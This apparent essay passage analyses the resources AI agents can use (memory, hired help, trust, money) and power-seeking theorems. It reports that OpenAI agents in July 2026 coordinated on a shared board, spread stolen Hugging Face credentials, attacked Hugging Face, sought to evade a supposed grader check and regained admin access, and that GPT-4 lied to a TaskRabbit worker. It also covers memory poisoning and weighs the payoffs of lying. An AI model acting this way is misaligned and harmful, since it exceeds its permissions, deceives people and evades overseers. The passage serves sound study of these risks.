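Mishra and Mishra measured success on tasks that can't be done without memory. In a typical case, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, and the customer asks the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, the customer asks for the refund without naming the amount, and the agent succeeds only if it pays the agreed amount. Software checked that the amount appeared nowhere in the later session and that the agent couldn't look it up. Other tasks involved IT operations and personal assistance. The study covered 23,440 sessions in total.

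Without memory, the agents completed none of these tasks. On the simplest ones, which needed one remembered fact, the five designs raised success to between 55% and 100%. Agents without memory completed 83% to 100% of tasks that needed nothing from earlier sessions.

The success rate without memory is zero by design, so the experiment measures how much memory helps on tasks that need it, not how often tasks need it. Suppose memory raises success from 0 to 80% on those tasks and has no effect on the rest. It then adds an average of 0.4 successes per task if half of an agent's tasks depend on earlier sessions, and 0.08 if one in ten does.

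In the hardest version, the customer changed the amount in a later session, and the agent had to use the latest figure. The table shows the range of success across the three kinds of work, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. The costs are for the simplest customer-support tasks.

| Design | Success when the fact had changed | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0% | $0.00046 |
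| Full replay | 95–100% | $0.00126 |
| Retrieval | 35–70% | $0.00073 |
| Rolling summary | 70–100% | $0.00095 |
| Fact store | 75–100% | $0.00066 |
| Hybrid | 50–80% | $0.00111 |

Memory costs so little that even full replay is worthwhile on any task worth more than a fraction of a cent. The choice of design matters much more for success. An agent can also fail after retrieving the right entry. Retrieval found the current value in 55 of the hardest sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

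*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents improve with practice. The agents saved experience over ten rounds of training tasks, then faced new tasks with their memory frozen. The study ran three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents with no memory succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% for agents that could look up records of their earlier attempts.

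### How stored information loses value

Stored facts can become outdated. Retrieval did badly on changed facts because it returned the old and new amounts together without showing which was current. Outdated entries also hurt designs that replace old facts. When Mishra and Mishra injected outdated records into the customer-support tasks at a rate of 30%, the hybrid's success rate fell by 25 percentage points.

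An outdated entry can be worse than no entry. Suppose an agent gains 1 by sending a parcel to the correct address and loses 2 by sending it to an old one. If the agent can't check a stored address, it gains on average by using it only if the address is more than two-thirds likely to be current. The risk is greater when a task needs several facts. If it needs five, and each independently has a 95% chance of being current, all five are current only 77% of the time.

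Agents can also preserve their own mistakes. Many memory systems save general rules as well as records of what happened, because a rule is shorter and easier to apply. An agent that finds a mug in a cupboard might save the rule "mugs are in cupboards". In later tasks it searches cupboards first and finds a few more mugs there. If someone deletes the rule, the records still show the agent searching cupboards, and a model that draws lessons from them may write the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction and found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it.

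Saved rules can lower an agent's success rate. In the researchers' experiments, agents that kept both records and rules succeeded 49.3% of the time on average, about four points less than agents that kept only records. On the science experiments, one model did slightly worse with both than with no memory (7.2% against 9.4%). The researchers' own method keeps the records, writes fresh advice for each task when it seems useful, and then discards the advice. It averaged 59.9%, but it also learns from past results which kind of advice to write, so discarding the advice may not explain the whole gain.

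Someone else can plant a false entry in an agent's memory. The agents in the AI Security Institute's July test left instructions where they expected other people's coding tools to pick them up, and anyone who can write to a shared store could do the same there. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes tests for two ways an entry can mislead an agent even if nobody planted it. One set of 300 questions checks whether a stored claim overrides evidence in the request, and another checks whether a preference about one subject affects answers about a different one.

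A new model may use old notes differently. Mishra and Mishra kept the memory software the same and changed only the model that acted on it, and success with retrieval on changed facts ranged from 30% to 95%. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) found that success with the built-in memory of OpenClaw, an agent program, varied by 21 points across three underlying models, which had to write the entries as well as use them. A model can also write good notes but use them poorly. In *LiveMACE* (2026), which tests agents on market decisions, a Gemini model built the largest store and scored 0.938 for the quality of its entries, but its score for using them, 0.497, was the lowest of the models tested. An operator who upgrades an agent's model may therefore have to retest the agent's old memory.

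### The message board of July 2026

The largest known case of agents sharing a memory occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some of them found a place where they could leave messages for others.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

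The board gave each agent information it could not have obtained alone, such as whether its task was possible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent working alone can hardly tell an impossible task from one it is doing badly, but on the board it could find other agents with the same task and compare results.

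Agents could also continue each other's work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer skipped some checks because its predecessor had already done them. It then became one of the main organisers and sent out hundreds of assignments.

The board also preserved results that the agents who produced them never saw. After one agent tried a risky experiment and its run ended, others noticed that it had not reported back and warned everyone against repeating the test. Several agents set up small programs to post a message after their own runs had finished, so that agents still working could learn about how OpenAI graded submissions. These experiments often didn't help the agents that ran them, and some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the rest. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones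 that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

Credentials spread in the same way. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them. OpenAI says this made them available to agents in later runs. Any agent on the board could then use a login, even if the agent that found it had no use for it.

The board had the same weaknesses as other memory systems. Within days it held so many entries that reading the full list became a problem, and one agent set up a separate folder for its own replies, which others copied. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but only 429 messages in the period carried a signature, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

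The most damaging weakness was a shared mistake. The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they reached each answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so agents could have got full marks with answers they already had. The first agent's notes to its successor repeated the mistake, and hundreds of agents then worked on ways around the supposed check.

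The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work because the agents hoped to find information about the grader there. They obtained Hugging Face's production credentials, some private data and four private code repositories, but none of it seems to have helped with the test. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and they had no chance to submit. The stolen material was therefore worth almost nothing to an agent trying to pass ExploitGym, although it would have been valuable to a thief.

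The incident also shows how hard it can be to revoke a shared memory. Agents had used an earlier board in the same system, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced the system and erased the messages. A new board appeared two days later. OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of the activity had been trained while agents were already using such boards, so deleting the messages did not remove what the model had learned about leaving them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stored key and code for using it, both left by earlier agents, and used them to regain administrator access to the system.

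This is not evidence about ordinary products, because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The safeguards OpenAI uses for customers were also off. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents sometimes made mistakes that the researchers took a while to catch. The researchers believe they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

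### What memory can be exchanged for

An agent can rarely sell its memory. Most entries concern one customer or one company's systems and mean little to anyone else. A buyer also can't judge an entry without reading it, and then has little reason to pay for it. On the message board, agents mostly gave information away, often with no clear benefit to their own task.

Memory is valuable because it makes other resources more useful. In the three-task example, suppose two sellers offer the dataset for $50 and one of them never delivers. An agent with no notes picks the honest seller half the time, so its $50 is worth 1/2. If it has a note from an earlier purchase that names the honest seller, the value of the $50 goes back to 2/3. The note adds 1/6, but only if the agent has money. Notes on which GPU provider has machines free, or which colleague answers quickly, work the same way.

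The exception is an entry that contains a secret. A saved password gives whoever holds it access to whatever it opens. Secrets are also what a thief is most likely to want from a memory store, as was the case with the support cases stolen through Drift. An operator can remove passwords and keys from entries before saving them, and the agent loses little if a proxy supplies the credentials instead.

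## Human relationships as a resource

Unlike money, files and logins, people decide whether to help. An agent's notes can record that a supplier usually accepts late changes to an order, but the supplier can still refuse the next one.

### How connections turn into money

Pierre Bourdieu's *The Forms of Capital* (1986) defines social capital as the resources, actual or potential, that come with belonging to a lasting network of people who know and recognise one another. How much of it a person has depends on how many people they can call on and on what those people have themselves, such as a bank manager's authority to approve loans.

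Social capital can become money, as when an acquaintance recommends someone for a job. Money can also become social capital, but not simply by paying people. Bourdieu's example is a gift, which the giver personalises so that it doesn't look like a payment. This mainly takes time and attention, and the delay before anyone returns the favour helps turn a plain debt into gratitude. Bourdieu wrote that anyone with money can get some goods at once, while others are available only through relationships kept up for a long time, as if for their own sake.

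Favours come without a signed contract, so the other person may never return them. Bourdieu called this the "risk of ingratitude" and thought that the risk of loss grows as people disguise the exchange more thoroughly. A friendship would also rank near the bottom of Menger's scale of saleable goods, because neither friend can sell it to a third party.

Agents mostly get their relationships through what Bourdieu called delegation, in which a group appoints someone to speak for it and that person can draw on connections the whole group built. A customer answers an agent's email because it comes from a company she has dealt with for years. The agent benefits from that relationship on its first day, and loses it when the company assigns the customer to someone else. Bourdieu added that a representative can misuse the group's connections, even against the group itself.

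An agent may be able to get help by persuading a stranger, paying someone, or relying on a person who has come to trust it. These relationships remain useful for very different lengths of time.

### Persuading a stranger

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that compared AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

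The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved people by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points.

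The AI models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. That advantage seems to come from fitting more factual claims into a conversation, so an agent that can send only one short email to a busy official would probably lose most of it.

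The fourth experiment measured persuasion through donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The estimate of the 14.7p gap is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

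The sums are small, partly because nobody could give more than £1. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £2 and brought in an extra 21p. Outside a paid study, an agent would first have to get a stranger to talk to it for ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people often matters more than how persuasive each message is. However, an agent can hold many conversations at once, unlike a canvasser.

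Persuasion also fades. When the researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI models' effect among those who answered about policy had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. An agent that expects to need someone's agreement next year therefore gains little by persuading them now.

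These figures are averages over many people, but a task often needs one particular person to agree. Among participants who initially opposed the policy statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, so more than half still didn't agree in either case.

### Hiring help

In 2023 OpenAI reported a test in which its model GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. According to *The TaskRabbit example* by ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, researchers gave the model a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250, and told it to hire someone to open an account with an online service. A researcher operated the browser on the model's instructions.

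The worker had opened the account about 15 minutes after his first message. The login page then showed the model a CAPTCHA, and a researcher prompted it to go back to the worker for help. The worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The CAPTCHA expired before the model submitted his last answer, and the model never got into the account. It had spent $28.64 plus a 10% tip on the worker's help.

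Several websites now sell human help directly to agents. The best known, RentAHuman, opened on 1 February 2026. An agent connected to the site can search a directory of people by location and hourly rate and message one of them, or post a listing. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, explains that the site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, typically a photo. In March the site had more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 active listings, and a co-founder said that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. By July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the site claimed 776,000 sign-ups.

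Outside researchers found much less activity. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on 20 February and found 303, with a median price of $25 per worker. The site's homepage gave a total of 12,049 that day, exactly the number of workers the 303 listings requested. One listing can request hundreds. The 11,300 figure from March probably also counts workers requested. Of the listings, 99 came through the channels built for software, though people can use those too. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no record of a worker taking the job.

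*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 real task listings on 31 May, all but one on RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 404 of them. Only 72 of the 779 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and those came from 20 displayed names. The labels are poor evidence of who made the request, since users or the site assign them. In February, 300 of the 303 listings had a "human" label, including all 99 that came through software channels. The rival sites were nearly empty. Human Pages had one listing in May and none open in August, while GoHireHumans had none in May and four in August.

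Listings can't show whether anyone did the work or received the money. Mehta and Deshkumar tried one small task and sent proof, but the requester never accepted their application or paid. Becher recounts that Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered his time for as little as $5 an hour and got almost no response. Founders advertising their own start-ups seemed to be closely directing the agents that did contact him.

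The median listing in February drew 29 applications, so agents with work to offer seem to be in short supply. If that lasts, an agent with money doesn't need to keep workers in reserve, because it can look for one when a task arrives.

The clearest case of an agent hiring people comes from Andon Labs, which also worked on the shop run by Claudius. The company signed a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna hired two full-time workers, whose legal employer is Andon Labs.

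### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, had a reputation for pleasing its users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, and many users protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, some of whom had become attached to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, according to ITPro.

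OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. At the time, only 0.1% of users chose the model on any given day. Business customers could use it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers could still reach it through the API.

The protest therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI said the complaints also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and tone. Affection was one reason for the protest, but some subscribers had also asked for more time to move creative work to another model. Once the newer models offered a similar manner, users had less reason to insist on GPT-4o.

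Nothing in these accounts shows that GPT-4o sought the protest or knew about it. Training that rewards answers people like can produce a habit of pleasing them, without any plan to win their support. The model also gained little option value in Kreps's sense, because it had no way to choose what to do with the extra months. The users kept a product they liked, and OpenAI avoided losing some of their subscriptions.

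### Scoring the three kinds

| | Generality | Storability | Convertibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a stranger | Medium: whatever strangers are free to give, if they reply | Low: about 15% of the effect on attitudes remained at follow-up | Low to medium: pence per conversation, sometimes information or a favour |
| Hired help | High: most physical jobs and a great deal of other work | Low: an hour of labour can't wait, though the money for it can | High from money into help, low from help into money |
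| Lasting trust | Low with one contact, higher with contacts in different positions | High, if someone keeps it up | Low: slow, uncertain and impossible to sell |

Hired help is something money buys, so its option value depends on having money. Suppose the three-task example had a fourth, equally likely task, photographing a shop front. An agent with network access, the $50 and the login could do three of the four. Access to a site where someone would take the photo for $25 would add the missing 1/4, but it would add nothing for an agent without money.

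Trust works more like the login. If the agent has no login but knows a colleague who can correct the record, and she agrees three times in four, the relationship is worth 1/4 in the original example. If she also has a budget and would buy the dataset just as readily, it is worth 1/2. She might also help with a task nobody had anticipated, which a login to one record can't do.

### What only people can supply

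An agent can draft a lease, but a person or a company has to be bound by it. Andon Labs signed for Luna's store, and the store's workers can hold the company to their contracts. More money, compute or credentials wouldn't give Luna that legal standing. A credential can make a computer accept an agent's signature, but it doesn't make the agent a party to the contract.

People can also do physical tasks for an agent. Of the 72 RentAHuman and Human Pages listings labelled as coming from agents or bots, 75% asked for physical action, compared with 45% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare treats that difference as unconfirmed because so few requesters posted the agent listings and 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork. Machines can do some of this work, but an agent can rarely get one to an arbitrary address the same day.

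Approval has to come from someone with the authority to give it. Luna gave one of its workers warnings and extra training for months before recommending dismissal, and people at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An agent with the right login might have been able to remove the worker from the rota, but that would not have dismissed them.

An approval is useful to an agent's owner mainly because the approver could have refused, so an agent that persuades too well can make approvals less useful. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. A manager who approves a purchase after 300 words of quick, confident argument may not have checked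 any of it.

Forgiveness matters because agents make mistakes. Money can compensate a customer for a late parcel, but the customer still decides whether to order again. Suppose an agent gets one job in twenty wrong. A client who leaves after the first mistake receives 19 good jobs on average, while a client who leaves after the second receives 38. Forgiving one mistake therefore doubles the relationship's value to the agent's owner, and the client receives one more bad job.

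### Slow to build and easy to lose

Lasting trust helps in an emergency only if someone has built it up beforehand. An agent can write a friendly message with almost no effort, but keeping up a relationship also takes the other person's time, which is as valuable as before. A birthday greeting may also mean less to her once she knows that software sends 10,000 of them. The agent needs persistent memory too, or it will greet an old contact as a stranger.

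Trust is tied to particular people. If the colleague who corrects the record changes jobs, the agent loses that help, and her successor may never have heard of the agent. Trust can also be tied to the agent's side of the relationship, which the company controls. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users kept their conversation history, but OpenAI decided which model would reply, and existing conversations continued with newer models by default.

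Deception can end a relationship at once. The TaskRabbit worker believed he was helping someone with poor eyesight, and he might not have helped again had he learned the truth. The test agents that used false identities to press an open-source maintainer never got his approval. Bourdieu thought that favours have their particular effect only while people don't see them as calculated, so even an honest agent may lose some goodwill if a contact learns that it was friendly on instructions.

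Whether lying gets an agent more approvals than honesty depends on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose people approve 60% of an honest agent's requests and 90% of a lying agent's, but each lie carries a one-in-ten chance that the other person finds out and refuses everything from then on. For a single request, the liar can expect 0.9 approvals and the honest agent 0.6. Over 20 requests, the honest agent can expect 12 approvals and the liar about eight, with the honest agent already ahead by the tenth request. This comparison ignores the harm to the person deceived.

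That calculation assumes only one agent is affected. Most agents use relationships that belong to a company, so a customer who catches one agent lying may stop answering the company's other agents, and perhaps its human staff.

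## How the six resources rank, and how far a ranking can hold

An operator can compare resources as different as a customer's trust and a $50 balance by asking how many tasks each helps with, how well it holds its value, what it can turn into and who can take it away. In the scores below, compute means machine time beyond what the agent needs to run at all. Human relationships means lasting trust and excludes hired help, which the agent buys with money. A high score is good in every column except revocability, where it means the agent can easily lose the resource.

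| Resource | Generality | Storability | Convertibility | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High: covers any task whose missing part is on sale | High: loses only fees and inflation | High: buys most things within minutes | Medium: a bank or token issuer can freeze it |
| Compute | Medium: helps with most software work and little else | Low: an idle hour is gone | Low to medium: resale takes a customer, and mining recovers a few per cent | High: the owner can switch off the machine |
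| Credentials | Low for one login, high for an inbox or administrator key | Medium: some last minutes, others years | Medium: some lead to more logins or to cloud spending | High, once somebody knows there is something to cancel |
| Network access | High, but only alongside other resources | None | High for obtaining other resources, low for resale | High: one firewall rule ends it |
| Persistent memory | Medium: helps with tasks that depend on earlier ones | Medium: files last, but facts go out of date | Low, apart from stored secrets | Medium: easy to erase, though copies may survive |
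| Human relationships | Low with one contact, higher with several | High, if someone keeps them up | Low: slow, uncertain and impossible to sell | Medium: the other person can end them at any time |

Money has the best scores. Credentials are the hardest to score because they vary so widely, from a ten-minute token to an administrator key. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because network access scores poorly on storability and revocability even though most of the other resources depend on it.

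### What turns into what

The rows of the next table show the resource an agent starts with, and the columns show the one it wants. "Cheap" means the agent can make the exchange within minutes and lose little value. "Costly" means the exchange is slow, uncertain or wasteful, and "blocked" means there is no ordinary, lawful way to do it. The agent starts offline in the network column and online in the others.

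| From | Money | Compute | Credentials | Network | Memory | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | – | Cheap | Cheap or blocked | Blocked | Cheap | Costly |
| Compute | Costly | – | Blocked | Blocked | Cheap | Costly |
| Credentials | Cheap or blocked | Cheap or blocked | – | Blocked | Cheap or blocked | Costly |
| Network access | Costly | Costly | Cheap or blocked | – | Cheap | Costly |
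| Persistent memory | Costly | Blocked | Cheap or blocked | Blocked | – | Costly |
| Human relationships | Costly | Costly | Costly | Costly | Costly | – |

"Cheap or blocked" marks exchanges whose difficulty depends on the particular item. An agent with money can buy an account with a data seller, but not a login to a hospital's patient records. It can use a login to a cloud account to get GPUs in minutes, but it can't do that with a login to a photo library.

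Some of the other marks are judgement calls. Memory can save an agent compute but can't supply it for a new job, so exchanging memory for compute counts as blocked. Money turns cheaply into memory only in the sense that an agent can buy a dataset and keep it. The agent can't buy notes on what a particular customer agreed to last month.

Human relationships are the only resource with no blocked routes to the others. A colleague can lend money, grant machine time, issue a login or look up what happened last year, though she may take a week or refuse. Relationships are also the only one of the six resources that can help an offline agent get a connection. Using any of the other five to gain someone's trust is difficult.

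### An order for an agent whose tasks nobody knows

Suppose an operator knows almost nothing about an agent's future tasks and equips it one resource at a time. A connection goes first because most of the others wait on it. After that, the operator adds whatever is worth most to an agent that already has everything higher on the list:

1. network access
2. money
3. credentials
4. persistent memory
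5. human relationships
6. compute

Compute comes last only because money, which can buy it, comes second. If the agent couldn't pay for anything, compute might rank third.

Taking away an agent's connection loses at least as much option value as taking away its money or its logins, because nearly every task that needs either one also needs a connection. (A password for a locked file on the agent's own machine is an exception.) This part of the ranking is fairly firm because it holds whatever the tasks are. A connection is worthless alone, but that affects only when the operator sees the benefit.

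Money also ranks above compute of the same value. If a GPU-hour costs $3, an agent with $30 can rent ten GPU-hours or spend the money on something else, so it can do everything that an agent with ten GPU-hours can do and more. This assumes that a provider will rent the agent a machine when it wants one, which isn't certain during a GPU shortage.

Whether money ranks above credentials is a judgement. In the three-task example, the login was worth more than the $50 only when the record task was more than 50% likely. Money is probably the better resource for an agent that may change employers, while an agent that stays inside a single company probably needs its logins more. The kind of credential also matters, since one engineer's cloud account let agents spend about $500,000.

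Ranking memory above human relationships is also a judgement, and a weaker one. Memory ranks higher because it costs a fraction of a cent per session, while building trust takes up other people's time. But a person still has to sign a lease or approve a dismissal, however much memory the agent has, so an agent that often needs a person's consent should rank relationships above memory.

### A theorem about keeping options open

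Researchers on AI risk have similarly asked whether some positions are better for an agent whatever its goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical answer in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled an agent that moves step by step between a limited number of positions and collects a reward at each one. In this model, a goal assigns a reward to each position, and a policy is a rule for where to move next.

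In the main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can't undo any of these choices. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay as long as it likes. The left-hand room also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must step out of the other each time it visits.

They define the power of a position as, roughly, the average reward per step that the agent could get from there across many possible goals, if it acted in the best way for each one. This is close to Kreps's calculation, with goals in place of tasks. Suppose every place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two. The place in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has a power of 0.58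 to 0.67, depending on how much weight the agent gives to the future.

Those numbers depend on how likely each goal is. If every likely goal rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore proved a result that doesn't depend on one choice of probabilities. It considers every way of shuffling a goal's rewards among the positions. If one move leads to a set of options that contains a relabelled copy of another move's options, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour the first move as favour the second.

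For example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to shutdown and the two places in the right-hand room. An agent that cares only about where it ends up would go right in the four cases where the 3 is in that room, and shut down in the other two.

The same counting works for the three-task example. Suppose one task has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, but nobody knows which task is the likely one. The money covers the likely task in two of the three possible cases and the login covers it in one, so money is the better choice unless the likely task is the record.

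The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent always follows the best possible policy and can see exactly what position it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some information is hidden in most real tasks and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended the result to a wide range of other decision procedures.

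The theorem is also about positions an agent can reach, not bank balances or GPUs. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also give an example in which gaining power is a detour that would be suboptimal for most goals.

### Where every goal agrees

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers only final outcomes and ignores rewards collected along the way. A position matters because of the odds of each outcome that the agent can produce from it. For example, one position might let the agent produce an even chance of outcomes A and B, while another might let it choose between that and a guarantee of A. An agent's goal is a score for each outcome, and the agent chooses the option with the highest average score.

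Tarsney represents ignorance about the goal with only three assumptions: swapping the scores of two outcomes gives an equally likely goal, no range of scores is impossible, and the agent is almost never indifferent between all the outcomes.

Two positions are easiest to compare when one allows everything the other does and more. For example, cash allows more than GPU-hours of the same value if renting is instant. Tarsney proves that an agent with an unknown goal is more likely than not to choose the position with more options, but it won't always, because some goals make no use of the extra ones.

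His Proposition 2 gives a stronger result for a position that widens the agent's options in every direction. Whatever odds the agent could produce before, it can now produce those and all slightly different ones, including odds with a little less of any outcome and a little more of any other. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take the best odds the agent could produce in the narrower position.
2. Since the agent isn't indifferent, it scores some outcome above another. Move a sliver of probability from a lower-scoring outcome to a higher-scoring one.
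3. The wider position allows these new odds, and their average score is higher.

Agents with almost any goal therefore prefer the wider position and would accept some small risk of a bad result to reach it.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might widen options in this way, since they can help with almost anything, but he admits that this "involves quite a bit of idealization". In the three-task example, for instance, another $50 does nothing for an agent that has to correct a record but lacks the login, so the money widens its options in only some directions. None of the six resources strictly meets the condition.

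### Where goals disagree

No single measure of how much each resource helps, such as the average odds of success over all outcomes, can reliably rank the resources for agents whose goals are unknown. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that for any complete ranking of positions, there is some population of goals that meets his three assumptions but for which the ranking doesn't correctly predict which position an agent is more likely to choose.

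The proof uses two positions, shown here with three outcomes. In the removal position, the agent chooses one outcome to rule out, and the other two each have probability 1/2. In the boost position, the agent chooses one outcome to favour, which gets probability 3/5, and the other two get 1/5 each.

One agent might be easy to please and score two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, while another is hard to please and scores only one outcome at 1.

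| Agent's goal | Removal position | Boost position |
|---|---|---|
| Two good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 4/5 |
| One good outcome, two bad | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easy-to-please agent does best by ruling out its one bad outcome, which guarantees it a good one. Boosting a good outcome instead would leave a 1/5 chance of the bad one. The hard-to-please agent does best by boosting its one good outcome, which gives it a 3/5 chance of getting it, compared with 1/2 if it removes a bad one. A population made up almost entirely of one type will therefore nearly always choose differently from a population of the other type, and any ranking that puts one position on top will be wrong for one of them.

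For an agent that runs a payroll, nearly any result will do as long as everyone gets paid, so it gains more from something that prevents a particular failure, such as a second login in case the main one stops working. For an agent searching for a new drug, few results are good enough, so it gains more from extra attempts, which require extra compute.

With more information about the goals, the two positions can be ranked. Suppose the best outcome scores 1, the worst 0, and the middle one m. Removing the worst outcome gives an average of (1 + m)/2, and boosting the best gives (3 + m)/5, so removal is better whenever m is above 1/3. If the three scores were drawn independently and uniformly from the same range, m would be above 1/3 two times in three, and removal would be the better guess. But this result depends on the assumed distribution of scores, and a different assumption could reverse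 it.

Tarsney notes that incomplete rankings matter less for agents with near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be in the best possible position for every goal, and one that came close would be nearly as well placed. An agent with $50 and a login is far from having that much power. If agents work among many others of comparable strength, as people do, seeking power is risky and closes off some options, so the general result predicts less about what they will do.

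### Useful to have, and worth pursuing

Gallow and Thorstad both doubt that results like these show agents will seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources on the way to the shop.

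Gallow also argues that having more options can be a burden, because choosing takes effort and other people may resent someone who has more than they do. Both drawbacks count against holding a resource. The first is easy to picture for a software agent, since an agent with 200 tools has more ways to pick the wrong one.

By his own calculations, an agent with random desires that faces a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either, but when choices come in sequence, it leans towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of five days, and taking a prize ends the game. The first day's prize is the agent's favourite one time in five, so four times in five the agent does better to wait.

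That tendency is weaker than it looks, because an agent that leans towards acts that might lead to more choices won't necessarily protect the choices it already has. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing roulette can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires leans towards playing it.

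Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make it valuable by definition. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is useful in the same trivial sense as free birthday candles.

Tarsney replies that his first two results are elementary but informative. They imply that agents may accept a loss or take a risk to reach a position with more options. They also cover things that people expect agents to want, such as survival and information. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney concedes that real choices usually open some options and close others, so an agent can rarely gain options without losing any.

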